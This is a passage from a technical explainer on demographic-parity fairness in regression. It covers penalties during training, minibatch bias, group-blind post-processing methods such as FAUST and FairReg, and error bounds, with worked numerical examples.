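| Tail parity above 50 | 100% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 25% / 25% | 0.0058 |
| Full parity | 75% / 75% | 50% / 50% | 25% / 25% | 0.0100 |

Localised parity loses the least accuracy of the adjustments here and gives equal pass rates at 50, but a slightly higher cut-off excludes the whole of B again. The adjustment moves every member of B who passes to just above 50, while the members of A who pass keep their scores of 50.1 to 50.2. Even if the cut-off stays at 50, a housing agency that works down the list of successful applicants in order of score will reach everyone from A before anyone from B.

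Tail parity protects against any rise in the cut-off and also equalises the order of the list, but it loses more than three times as much accuracy. It gives no protection if the cut-off falls. An agency that lowered the cut-off to 49.95 to expand its programme would admit all of A but only half of B. The interval variant of localised parity suits a cut-off that may move either way within a known range. A developer can also limit the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance during training, which covers every cut-off but allows some difference between the groups at each.

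Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen scores may hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution, and that an organisation could use localised parity as a superficial show of compliance. They recommend publishing the chosen scores and shares and testing how the results change under other choices. The testing matters more for an outsider, because the table's third row would look perfect to an auditor who checked only the official cut-off.

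## How is the penalty added while a model is trained?

The formulas so far give each prediction separately. When a model is trained, its predictions cannot be adjusted separately because they all depend on the same coefficients or network weights. The developer therefore adds the fairness penalty to the prediction error, and the training algorithm searches for the values of those coefficients or weights that give the lowest total.

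### Linear regression with a penalty on averages

A linear model predicts x'β, which is each feature times its coefficient, summed. Let d be the difference between the two groups' average features, so that the gap between their average predictions is d'β. If all variables are measured from their overall averages, the model needs no intercept and the objective is

E[(Y − x'β)²] + λ · (d'β)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

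(Σ + λ · dd') β = E[xY],

where Σ = E[xx'] is the second-moment matrix of the features. Without a penalty, the solution is β0 = Σ⁻¹E[xY]. With one, the Sherman-Morrison formula for the inverse of such a sum gives

β = β0 − λ · (d'β0) / (1 + λ · q) · Σ⁻¹d, with q = d'Σ⁻¹d.

Multiplying both sides by d' shows what happens to the gap between the averages:

d'β = d'β0 / (1 + λ · q).

If k is the share of this gap that remains, the squared error rises by (1 − k)² · (d'β0)² / q.

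Suppose two equally large groups have the same average test score, but members of A have two more years of experience on average. Both features have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 2, so q = 4/3. The unpenalised model adds 2 thousand dollars to the predicted salary for each year of experience and 1 thousand for each test point.

| λ | Coefficient of experience | Coefficient of test score | Gap between averages | Added squared error |
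|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 6.75 |
| No limit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The penalty reduces the coefficient of experience, the feature on which the groups differ. It raises the coefficient of the test score, because scores correlate with experience and can replace some of the lost information.

q measures how well the features reveal group membership. The product p1 · p2 · q is the share of the variance in membership that a linear regression on the features explains, which is one third here. If group membership is a feature, that share is 1 and the penalty multiplies the gap by p1 · p2 / (p1 · p2 + λ), the same factor as in the unrestricted optimum. Closing the gap would then add 4 to the squared error. The model in the table adds 12 because it cannot lower predictions for people with long experience without also lowering them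 for those in B.

### What should the penalty compare?

*Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression* (Calders, Karim and colleagues, 2013) was the first paper to study linear regression under constraints of this kind. One constraint makes the groups' average predictions equal, as in the last row of the table. Another balances the groups' average residuals, the differences between predictions and outcomes. The paper also uses propensity models, which estimate group membership from other features, to exclude the part of a gap that accepted features explain.

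Balancing residuals across groups is a different aim from parity, since a perfect predictor has balanced residuals however far apart the groups' outcomes are. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) penalizes the difference between each group's average residual and that of a reference group, with a separate penalty and weight for each group. For continuous outcomes, the penalty is the signed difference, not its square or absolute value. It therefore keeps pushing the difference in the same direction after it reaches zero, so the user has to choose a weight that doesn't push it too far.

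*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) bases its penalty on the differences in predictions between every member of one group and every member of the other. Pairs get more weight when the two people's recorded outcomes are similar. The individual version of the penalty squares each difference before averaging, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel. The group version averages first and then squares, which allows them to cancel. If all pairs have a weight of 1, the group version is the squared gap between the groups' average predictions, and the individual version is that squared gap plus the variance of the predictions within each group.

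| Penalty for the eight people | No adjustment | Averages equalised | Strict parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap between averages | 10.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared W2, pairing equal ranks | 14.25 | 3.69 | 0 |
| Average squared difference over all pairs | 21.00 | 10.44 | 8.59 |

With equal weights, the all-pairs penalty reaches zero only if everyone receives the same prediction. It therefore penalises variation within groups as well as differences between them.

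Both versions are convex in the coefficients, so a standard solver can find the best model. The number of pairs is a practical problem. Berk and colleagues' racial split of the crime data gives about 400,000 pairs, of which they sampled 454. Using more pairs barely changed the results, and on some other datasets it made the solver unstable.

They also introduced the "price of fairness", which is the lowest error possible when the penalty may be at most a share α of its original value, divided by the error of the unpenalised model. In the salary example, suppose the unpenalised model has a mean squared error of 20. Halving the gap leaves a quarter of the squared gap, so α = 0.25. The error rises to 23, which gives a ratio of 23/20 = 1.15. Closing the gap completely gives a ratio of 1.6.

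Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues point out in *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) that when only the averages are equal, the top 10% of predicted earners could still all be of one gender. They penalise the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which uses kernels to measure the dependence between predictions and group. Kernels are functions that score how similar two values are. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if predictions and group are independent.

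Li and colleagues' exact solution, however, uses a linear kernel for the predictions, which detects only differences in averages. If a linear kernel also compares group membership, coded 0 or 1, the penalty is (p1 · p2 · gap)², where p1 and p2 are the groups' shares of the data and gap is the difference between their average predictions. For the same gap, this penalty is about 28 times smaller for groups of 5% and 95% than for equal groups. Their normalised version divides by the variance of group membership, leaving p1 · p2 · gap². This is the part of Chzhen and Schreuder's unfairness measure that comes from differences in averages.

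Their work also gives a reason to penalise predictions instead of removing group information from the inputs. In one simulation, an input is correlated with the sensitive variable, and subtracting the correlated part leaves a cleaned input. The true outcome is positive when the cleaned input and the sensitive variable have the same sign, and negative otherwise. This outcome is independent of the sensitive variable, so an accurate model can be fair. But a model that uses only the cleaned input cannot predict the outcome's sign. A more recent method, *FnRGNN* (2025), trains a graph neural network (a model for linked data) on a regression task and aligns the groups' internal representations during training, which is a stronger requirement than aligning the predictions.

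### A limit at every cut-off

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit covers the whole distribution of predictions, but it requires a separate constraint for each group at every possible cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues reduce training under these constraints to a series of weighted learning problems that ordinary software can solve.

1. They scale outcomes and predictions to lie between 0 and 1 and choose N evenly spaced cut-offs, 40 in their experiments. Rounding predictions down to this grid leaves N cut-offs to check for each group and adds at most 1/N to the loss.
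2. They treat each prediction as a series of yes/no answers about whether it reaches each cut-off. If the loss is half the squared error, a "yes" at cut-off z costs z − y for someone with outcome y, up to a common scale. Reaching a cut-off therefore reduces the loss when it is below the outcome and increases the loss when it is above.
3. They add a charge for each group and cut-off. If too few members of B reach a cut-off, the charge makes a "yes" cheaper for members of B there.
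4. They train a model on these costs, measure how far it violates each limit, and update the charges. A larger violation raises the corresponding charge by a larger factor.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until neither a new model nor new charges could improve the result by more than a set amount. The final predictor chooses one of the trained models at random.

Suppose the cut-offs are 0.1 apart and, for members of B, the penalty subtracts 0.15 from the loss added by passing 0.6. For someone with an outcome of 0.55, that added loss falls from 0.05 to −0.10, so the best prediction moves up from the interval 0.5–0.6 to 0.6–0.7. For someone with an outcome of 0.45, the added loss at 0.6 falls to zero, but reaching 0.6 also requires passing 0.5, which adds 0.05, so the best prediction doesn't move up. The penalty thus raises predictions for people whose outcomes are just below the cut-off, like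 the penalties in localised parity.

The direct version of step 4 needs one training row for each combination of person and cut-off, so half of the crime dataset with 40 cut-offs becomes about 40,000 rows. A shortcut replaces each person's outcome with the prediction that has the lowest total cost, then fits an ordinary least-squares regression to these revised outcomes. The theoretical guarantee applies only to the direct version, which Agarwal and colleagues ran only on their three smallest datasets. The shortcut was much faster and mostly gave comparable trade-offs, although on income data it did slightly worse than an earlier method for fair classification.

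The random choice in step 5 is essential because averaging the models instead can undo parity. Suppose each group has two members, and two models both predict 0 and 1 for the members of A. For the members of B, the first model predicts 0 and 1, and the second predicts 1 and 0. Each model satisfies parity, and so does a random choice between them. Their average predicts 0 and 1 in A but 0.5 for both members of B. The disadvantage of choosing randomly is that two identical people can receive different predictions, as they can with random tie-breaking.

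### How does a neural network learn from a distribution penalty?

Gradient descent trains a neural network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the objective, then moving the weights in the direction that lowers it. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *findr*, train a credit-risk model this way with a Wasserstein penalty in the objective. The computer sorts each group's scores, matches them by rank and calculates the distance exactly. As long as the order stays the same, the distance is a simple function of the scores, so the chain rule gives its derivative with respect to the weights. The distance has no derivative at some points, such as where matched scores are equal, but these are rare enough for training to work.

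In the example of eight people, setting λ = 0.25 changes the best predictions for the highest-ranked person in each group to 8.5 in A and 5.5 in B, compared with 10 and 4 without the penalty. At 8.5, the accuracy term pulls the prediction up with a force of 2 · 1.5/8 = 0.375, and the squared W2 penalty pulls it down with an equal force of 0.25 · 2 · 3/4 = 0.375. Gradient descent therefore stops at the same prediction as the formula, provided that the network is flexible enough to reach it.

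Gradient-based training doesn't work directly with total variation or the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. A tiny change in one prediction usually changes neither the number of exact matches between the groups' predictions nor the share of people below any important cut-off, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A common solution is to replace the step at each cut-off with a smooth curve. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) does this and averages the difference between groups over a sample of cut-offs. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses smoothed measures as constraints instead of penalties.

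In one simulation, Medina-Olivares and colleagues generated 10,000 borrowers, 30% of them in the sensitive group, and made one feature higher on average in the other group. They penalised W1 separately among people who defaulted and people who did not, which is a different criterion from demographic parity. As λ rose, that feature's coefficient shrank towards zero while the others changed relatively little, much as in the linear regression above.

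### Why do small batches bias the gradient?

Large networks usually train on small random batches of data. This adds noise to the prediction error but no bias, because the average error over many batches equals the error in the whole dataset. It does bias a penalty on the difference between groups, because the average penalty over many batches differs from the penalty computed on the whole dataset.

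Suppose that a batch contains m random people from each group. Even for the simplest penalty, the expected squared gap between the batch averages is

(true gap)² + (VA + VB)/m,

where VA and VB are the variances of the predictions within the groups. With one person from each group, the expected penalty for the eight people is 21.00 instead of 10.56, the same as in the all-pairs penalty. With four from each group it is 13.17. The extra term depends on the predictions, so its gradient pushes them towards their own group's average.

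This push can be strong. Suppose the groups are equally large, λ = 2.25 and each batch has four people from each group. A sufficiently flexible model trained on these batches keeps only 47% of each person's distance from their group's average. With 64 people from each group, it keeps 93%. A penalty on the true averages would not change these distances.

Wasserstein distances have the same problem. Under strict parity, both groups of four receive predictions of 1.5, 3, 5 and 7, so the W2 distance is zero. But the average squared difference between the predictions for one random person from each group is 8.59, so training on such pairs would keep pushing all predictions together. Averaging over more batches removes the noise but not this bias. *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein* (2019) uses the average distance over batches as the objective and proves that its gradient estimates are unbiased,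 but this average is not the distance between the full distributions. Larger samples do reduce the problem. *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives* (2026) proves that sample gradients of the squared W2 penalty approach the population gradients as the sample grows.

When the penalty is the squared gap between group averages, a simple unbiased estimate is the product of the gaps measured in two independent batches. Because the errors in the two batches are independent, the product equals the squared true gap on average, although a single product can be negative. Another method uses the fact that a squared gap is the maximum of 2 · v · gap − v² over all numbers v. For a fixed v, this expression is linear in the gap, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate of it, and training can adjust v along with the model. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair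 Risk Minimization* (2021) proves that its algorithm, which uses another measure of dependence, converges even with batches of one person.

For whole distributions, one can switch to a distance made of averages over pairs of people. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, recommend the Cramér distance, which is based on the squared difference between the groups' shares below each cut-off, added up over all cut-offs. Twice this sum equals

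2 · E|a − b| − E|a − a'| − E|b − b'|,

where a and a' are predictions for two random members of A, and b and b' for two random members of B. For the eight people it is 7.25 − 3.375 − 1.25 = 2.625. A batch can estimate each of the three averages without bias if it never pairs a person with themselves. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) builds unbiased gradients in a similar way for the squared maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarities within and between groups using a kernel.

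Changing the distance to remove the bias also changes whose predictions move, and so the compromise between the groups. Squared W2 acts most strongly on people whose predictions are far from those of their counterparts at the same rank in the other group. The Cramér distance acts most strongly where the groups' shares of predictions below a cut-off differ most, which for the eight people is between 3 and 7.

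Random batches may also contain too few members of a small group. If B is 5% of the data, a random batch of 64 has about three members of B on average, and about 4% of batches have none. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* shows that gradient estimates for its regulariser are unbiased if every batch contains a fixed number of members from each group.

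Batches cause a different problem for methods that enforce a limit inside the network. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* adds a final layer that adjusts the predictions in each batch to meet the limit, so a person's prediction depends on who else is in the batch. When batches are small at prediction time, the method allows single batches to break the limit and updates a penalty from batch to batch so that the batches together meet it. Two identical applicants who arrive on different days can still get different predictions.

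### Training or post-processing?

Adding a penalty during training requires control over that training, which a company that buys its model may not have. Generali Lince and colleagues consider such control unrealistic in many settings and prefer post-processing, which works with any existing model. Post-processing can also involve some training. FRAPPÉ trains a neural network to correct an existing model, and FairReg, from *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024), finds its adjustment by gradient descent on data without outcomes.

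Under squared error, a developer who has a good estimate of η and may use group membership for predictions has little reason to train with a penalty, because post-processing gives the best predictor for every λ. A penalty is more useful when the same coefficients must apply to every group, or when the coefficients must be easy to interpret.

The restriction to one set of coefficients can greatly increase prediction error. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have the same average on a single feature, with a standard deviation of 3 in A and 1 in B, and the unconstrained prediction equals the feature. A penalty on averages has no effect, because the averages already match. To give both groups the same distribution of predictions, a linear model with one slope must set it to zero, which adds 5 to the mean squared error. If the feature is normally distributed in each group, using a slope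 of 2/3 in A and 2 in B also achieves parity and adds only 1.

*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) generalises this correction to many features and to partial parity. The generalised correction rescales the slopes and shifts the intercept in each group without retraining the model. The paper also divides the unfairness of a linear model into four parts, which are the effect of the group variable, differences in average features, the interaction of these two, and differences in spread. The interaction can be negative. For example, if two groups are equal in size and the group variable lowers A's predictions by 3 while A's features raise them by 4, the first three parts are 2.25, 4 and −6, which add up to 0.25. Deleting the group variable and leaving the other coefficients unchanged would increase the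 gap between average predictions from 1 to 4.

Post-processing can also have restrictions, for example if a university wants its predicted grades to follow a normal curve. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, show that the excess risk is then at most twice the sum of the excess risk from strict parity alone and the squared W2 distance from the barycentre to the closest permitted distribution. The factor of two is unnecessary for two groups and squared error, because of the identity behind the strict-parity formula. If strict parity alone gives an excess risk of 3.56 and the squared distance is 0.5, the total excess risk is 4.06, while the bound is 8.12.

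A distribution penalty can also make training harder by creating several local minima. Suppose two uncorrelated, normally distributed features have the same averages in groups A and B. The first has a standard deviation of 3 in A and 1 in B, and the second has 1 in A and 3 in B. With coefficients (1, 1) or (1, −1), both groups' predictions have a standard deviation of √10, so W2 is zero. At their midpoint, (1, 0), the standard deviations are 3 and 1, and squared W2 is 4. The penalty is therefore not convex, because a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Gradient descent may settle near either fair solution, depending on where it starts, even if the other is more accurate.

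The squared error of a linear model is convex, and so are the cross-pair penalties of Berk and colleagues, because their pairs stay fixed. W2 pairs people by rank, and the ranks change with the coefficients, so a W2 penalty may not be convex. Post-processing avoids this difficulty by choosing the groups' quantile functions directly, which keeps equal ranks matched. Wang and colleagues show that, under a standard condition, choosing these functions is a convex problem whenever the expected loss is convex in the prediction. Their convergence results assume that the expected loss is known. When it isn't, they use the losses on observed outcomes instead.

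## What changes when group membership is unknown at prediction time?

The group-aware formulas use each person's rank within their own group, so applying them requires knowing that group. Lenders and insurers often lack this information or are not allowed to use it. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. In the European Union, insurers have had to ignore sex when setting individual premiums since 21 December 2012, after a Court of Justice ruling ended their exemption. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) also cites Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts automated decisions based on data such as race or religious belief.

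The group-aware recipe conflicts with a rule of this kind. Among the eight people, two with the same unconstrained prediction of 4 ended up with 3 and 7 only because their groups differed. A group-blind predictor must give the same prediction to everyone with the same features. This does not produce parity by itself, because features such as occupation or postcode often correlate with group.

The developer of a group-blind predictor still needs group labels for some people, to learn how features relate to groups. US mortgage lenders collect applicants' ethnicity, race and sex for monitoring, but for many other loans the lender would have to get such data elsewhere.

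### Why not guess the group?

The group-aware recipe can fail when it uses groups predicted from people's features instead of their true groups, as Generali Lince and colleagues show with a small example.

Groups A and B are equally large. Each person has one feature, x, and the outcome equals x exactly. In A, x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and in B from 0.5 to 1. Anyone with x below 0.5 must belong to A, while someone with x above 0.5 is twice as likely to belong to B as to A. The best guess of a person's group is therefore A if x is below 0.5 and B if it is above.

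With true membership, the recipe predicts 0.75x + 0.25 for A and 1.5x − 0.5 for B, which spreads both groups' predictions evenly from 0.25 to 1. With guessed membership, it applies B's formula to half of group A. As a result, 25% of A gets a prediction of at least 0.625, compared with 50% of B.

The difference between the groups' average predictions falls from 0.25 to 0.094, so more than a third of it remains. The overall average also drops, from 0.625 to 0.578, because the method treats 75% of people as members of B, the group whose predictions the recipe lowers. Averaging the two formulas, weighted by each person's probability of belonging to each group, works even less well here, leaving half of the difference.

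Making predictions independent of the guessed group doesn't solve the problem either. In another example from the same paper, a predictor perfectly satisfies parity between the guessed groups, but 40% of one true group and 60% of the other get predictions between 0.3 and 0.55.

### The strict solution

In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) derive the best strictly fair group-blind predictor for two groups. They start from Chzhen and Schreuder's lemma that parity depends only on the features that are more common in one group than in the other.

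In the example, A and B overlap above 0.5, where B is twice as dense as A. Each member of A in that range can be paired with a member of B who has the same x. A group-blind predictor gives both people the same prediction, so these pairs cannot create a gap. The unpaired people are the half of A below 0.5 and half of B, spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Parity holds exactly when predictions have the same distribution in the two unpaired groups. The unpaired share of each group, m, is the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions, which is 0.5 here.

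A signed score records which surplus a person's features belong to and how strongly:

Δ(x) = P(A | x)/p1 − P(B | x)/p2.

Δ is positive for feature values more common in A, negative for those more common in B, and zero for those equally common in both. In the example, Δ is 2 for feature values below 0.5 and −2/3 for those above.

The size of the score determines how much accuracy it takes to move a prediction. Everyone below 0.5 is surplus, but above 0.5 only one person in three is. A group-blind predictor cannot single out that person, so changing the prediction for one surplus member of B means changing it for three people. Suppose a pair, one from each surplus, has unconstrained predictions h1 and h2 and scores of absolute size a1 and a2. The best common prediction y minimises

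(h1 − y)²/a1 + (h2 − y)²/a2,

which gives

y = (a2 · h1 + a1 · h2)/(a1 + a2), at a cost of (h1 − h2)²/(a1 + a2).

Optimal transport then finds the pairing with the lowest average cost. In the example, the scores are the same throughout each surplus, so the best pairing matches people of equal rank, and the person at 0.2 is paired with the person at 0.7. Their common prediction gives 0.2 a weight of 1/4 and 0.7 a weight of 3/4, so both get 0.575. A person at x gets x + 0.375 if x is below 0.5 and x − 0.125 if x is above 0.5.

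When scores vary, the best pairing may not match predictions by rank. Dividing by a1 + a2 reduces the penalty for pairing two distant predictions when both people's features clearly indicate a group, because fewer other predictions have to move with theirs. People with a score of zero keep their unconstrained prediction.

Divol and Gaucher prove that this predictor exists and is unique, provided, roughly, that people with the same score have different unconstrained predictions. The pairing has no general formula, so it has to be computed numerically. If group membership is a feature, the scores are 1/p1 and −1/p2, and the common prediction becomes the familiar p1 · h1 + p2 · h2.

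### Fairness without the original order

The strict solution can reverse the order of people within a group. A member of A with x = 0.49 gets 0.865, while another with x = 0.51 gets only 0.385. The group-aware recipe never does this, but Divol and Gaucher prove that a group-blind one must whenever the unconstrained predictor violates parity and every combination of features can occur in either group.

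Suppose a strictly fair group-blind predictor did preserve the order in both groups. Its predictions would have the same distribution in A and B, so any given prediction would have the same rank in both. Since the order is unchanged, a person with that prediction would also have the same rank in both groups on the unconstrained prediction. This would be true at every rank, so the unconstrained predictions would already have had the same distribution in both groups.

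Divol and Gaucher point out that the correction could disadvantage highly qualified members of a protected group. In the example, group A has lower outcomes, yet the correction reduces the predictions for its most successful half.

### Relaxing parity without group membership

Generali Lince and colleagues extend this approach to relaxed parity. Their penalty, U, is m times the distance between the predictions in the two surpluses. With squared W2 as the distance, the problem for a matched pair is to choose y1 and y2 that minimise

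(h1 − y1)²/a1 + (h2 − y2)²/a2 + λ · (y1 − y2)².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives the remaining gap, g, and the two predictions:

- g = (h1 − h2) / (1 + λ · (a1 + a2))
- y1 = h1 − λ · a1 · g
- y2 = h2 + λ · a2 · g

The cost of matching the pair is then λ · (h1 − h2)² / (1 + λ · (a1 + a2)), and optimal transport again finds the pairing with the lowest average cost.

For the pair at 0.2 and 0.7 with λ = 0.375, the denominator is 1 + 0.375 · 8/3 = 2, so the gap halves from 0.5 to 0.25. The lower prediction rises to 0.3875 and the higher one falls to 0.6375, each halfway to their shared strict value of 0.575.

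When group membership is unknown, the factor that shrinks each gap depends on the scores, whereas in the group-aware case it is the same for every gap. At the same λ, a pair with scores of 0.2 and −0.2 would keep 87% of its gap, because closing it would mean changing many predictions to remove little surplus. The pairing can also change with λ. When λ is small, the cost is close to λ · (h1 − h2)², so the best pairing follows ranks, and the scores matter more as λ grows. A developer therefore can't always get an intermediate predictor by averaging the unconstrained and strict ones, as they can in the group-aware case.

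With total variation, each pair either merges or stays as it is:

- if (h1 − h2)²/(a1 + a2) ≤ λ, both people get the strict common value, (a2 · h1 + a1 · h2)/(a1 + a2);
- otherwise both keep their unconstrained predictions.

The matching cost is the smaller of λ and (h1 − h2)²/(a1 + a2). At λ = 0.125, the best pairing in the example matches the person at 0.2 with someone at about 0.53 instead of 0.7, and both get a prediction of 0.45. People below 1/6 or above 5/6 keep their original predictions. Those below 1/6 all belong to A and have the lowest outcomes, so total variation again leaves the predictions for the worst-off people unchanged.

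The table compares the rules in this example. The weight of 0.625 for squared W2 leaves the same difference between averages as guessing the group.

| Rule | Prediction if x is below 0.5 | Prediction if x is above 0.5 | Average in A | Average in B | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | x | x | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Guess the group, then group-aware recipe | 0.75x + 0.25 | 1.5x − 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.625 | 0.025 |
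| Group-blind, squared W2, λ = 0.625 | x + 0.234 | x − 0.078 | 0.578 | 0.672 | 0.018 |
| Group-blind, strict | x + 0.375 | x − 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.047 |
| Group-aware, strict | 0.75x + 0.25 (all in A) | 0.75x + 0.25 in A, 1.5x − 0.5 in B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.021 |

Guessing group membership loses about a third more accuracy than the relaxed group-blind rule for the same difference between group averages. Strict parity loses more than twice as much accuracy when group membership is unknown as when it is known.

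### Why the penalty can exceed the true gap

U equals the actual distance between the groups' predictions for total variation, but it can be larger than that distance for squared W2. In the example, before any adjustment, the surpluses are 0.5 apart at every rank, so U is 0.5 · 0.5² = 0.125, whereas the squared W2 distance between the full groups is 0.083.

The difference arises because U ignores the people whom the two groups have in common. U therefore allows only a single move of 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the sum of squared distances. True W2 can instead move that person by 0.25 to where a shared person was, and the shared person by another 0.25, which adds a total of 0.125.

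Generali Lince and colleagues show that the excess is at most a constant times the squared range of predictions times the smaller of m and 1 − m. It disappears when features reveal group membership completely (m = 1) or not at all (m = 0). U is zero only under strict parity, so a very large λ still leads to the right limit. At intermediate weights, however, the predictor is optimal for U, and another group-blind predictor might balance accuracy and the true W2 distance better. Anyone reporting a fairness level should therefore measure that distance directly.

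### FAUST, step by step

The formulas require the unconstrained predictor and each person's exact score. FAUST, an algorithm by Generali Lince and colleagues, estimates both and solves the matching problem on a sample.

1. Train an ordinary regression model for the outcome and a classifier for the probability of belonging to each group. The main experiments used linear and logistic regression. The sample for the remaining steps doesn't need outcomes.
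2. Estimate the group shares and calculate each person's score. Put people with positive scores in one set and those with negative scores in another, leaving out anyone whose score is within 0.000001 of zero.
3. Weight each person by the size of their score and rescale the weights to sum to 1 in each set. The weighted sets then stand in for the two surpluses.
4. Calculate the matching cost for every pair across the sets, using the formula for the chosen penalty and λ.
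5. Solve the optimal transport problem. The solution may divide one person's weight among several partners.
6. Apply the prediction formula to each pair and average the results over a person's partners. This average is the person's target. Anyone left out in step 2 keeps the unconstrained prediction as their target.
7. Train another model, a random forest in the experiments, to predict the targets from just two inputs, the unconstrained prediction and the score.

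For a new applicant, the first two models supply those inputs and the last one returns the prediction, so nobody has to ask for the applicant's group. The matching takes place in two dimensions regardless of the number of features, which helps when data is limited.

The number of pairs is the main computational burden. In the worst case, the time for step 5 grows slightly faster than the cube of the sample size, although the algorithm ran in seconds with about 10,000 people. Matching within small batches lets it handle much larger samples. The final model can also smooth the sharp jumps that total variation requires, because a random forest averages many trees.

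Errors in the method's first two models affect its results differently. When Generali Lince and colleagues added noise to the group probabilities, the gap between groups grew while the prediction error stayed about the same. Noise in the outcome predictions increased the prediction error but left the gap about the same. A lender could therefore have an accurate model that fails on fairness only because its group classifier is poor, and the prediction error would not reveal the problem.

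### FairReg and FRAPPÉ

FairReg, the method of *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, needs the same two estimates but does no matching. It restricts predictions to a grid of 2L + 1 evenly spaced values between −B and B, where B bounds the unconstrained predictions. For each person, it assigns a probability to every grid value and draws one at random. Parity then becomes a finite list of conditions, which require the share of each group that receives a given value to be within a tolerance ε of the overall share.

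As in localised parity, each condition has a charge. The probability that a person with features x receives the value y is proportional to

exp(β · [C(x, y) − (η(x) − y)²]),

where C(x, y) adds up, over the groups, the charge for that group and value times 1 − P(group | x)/(group share). Suppose too many members of A receive the value 6. A positive charge on A at 6 then makes this value less likely for people whose features are typical of A and more likely for the others. The number β controls the randomness. A high β concentrates the probability on the best value but makes the charges harder to find, while a low β adds up to log(2L + 1)/β to the squared error.

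FairReg finds the right penalties by minimising a convex function. Each step needs only one person's features, not their outcome or group label, so FairReg can learn from a stream of applicants without storing their data. It also handles more than two groups, which FAUST cannot. However, it can give different predictions to two people with identical features.

The tolerance is looser than it looks, because small differences at many grid values can add up. One of the paper's experiments uses 57 values and a tolerance of 1/256. With those settings, the share of a group with predictions below some cut-off could still differ from the overall share by about 11 percentage points. Like total variation, the conditions also don't account for how far apart the predictions are.

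*FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) converts any method that trains with a fairness penalty into one that corrects a model that has already been trained. The corrected prediction is the original prediction plus a learned function of the features. Because the correction is separate from the original model, the two can learn from different data, and Ţifrea and colleagues report better results on tasks where only some people have group labels.

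Any group-blind predictor equals the unconstrained one plus some function of the features, so adding a correction to the unconstrained predictor doesn't restrict which group-blind predictors are possible. The difficulty is finding the right correction. Generali Lince and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units for the correction, and penalized the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' predictions. They found that training became unstable when the penalty's weight was high, so the error kept rising without the model reaching parity.

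### What happens when the groups are almost alike?

If features have the same distribution in both groups, every group-blind predictor satisfies parity, as Chzhen and Schreuder note, so the unconstrained one needs no adjustment. If the distributions differ even slightly, strict parity can require more than a slight adjustment.

Suppose a feature takes two values, high and low, with unconstrained predictions of 1 and 0. The value is high for 50.1% of people in group A and 49.9% in group B. If high and low get different predictions, the groups' distributions differ slightly, which violates strict parity. Everyone must therefore get 0.5, and the excess risk is 0.25. A group-aware rule that can randomise could satisfy strict parity with an excess risk of only 0.0005.

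Relaxation matters much more when group membership is unknown at prediction time than when it is known. The scores are 0.004 and −0.004, so a squared W2 penalty with λ = 1 keeps 99.2% of the difference between the high and low predictions. The resulting model is almost fully accurate and has a tiny gap between the groups.

Generali Lince and colleagues found a similar collapse in a simulation. Two features, X1 and X2, each had a variance of 1, and the outcome was 2 · X1 − X2 plus noise. X2 was unrelated to group, while the average of X1 was γ in one group and −γ in the other. They imposed strict parity and varied γ from 0.01 to 1. The unconstrained predictor's mean squared error was 0.25 throughout. At low γ, FAUST pulled predictions towards the overall mean, and its error was much larger. When γ was above about 0.1, its predictions varied more with the features, and as γ approached 1 they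 converged to those of the group-aware optimum.

They attribute the collapse to the lack of a group signal to construct the matching from. The two-value example suggests that strict parity is also part of the cause. But strict parity can't explain a complete collapse in the simulation, because predicting −X2 satisfies parity at every γ and has an excess risk of 4, compared with 5 for predicting the mean. Estimation error probably explains some of the rest. When the true scores are close to zero, the estimated scores are mostly noise but still exceed FAUST's cut-off of 0.000001 for nearly everyone. A developer whose classifier can barely tell the groups apart should check whether the unconstrained model already meets the tolerance before adjusting anything.

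### How low can the error go?

Zhao proves a lower bound that doesn't depend on the algorithm. Under strict parity, the root-mean-square errors in the two groups must add up to at least the W2 distance between the groups' outcomes:

error in A + error in B ≥ W2(outcomes in A, outcomes in B).

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Each group's error is at least the distance between the distributions of its outcomes and its predictions. Both groups have the same distribution of predictions, so these two distances add up to at least the distance between A's and B's outcome distributions. The same argument works for average absolute error and W1, so the two groups' average absolute errors add up to at least the difference between their average outcomes.

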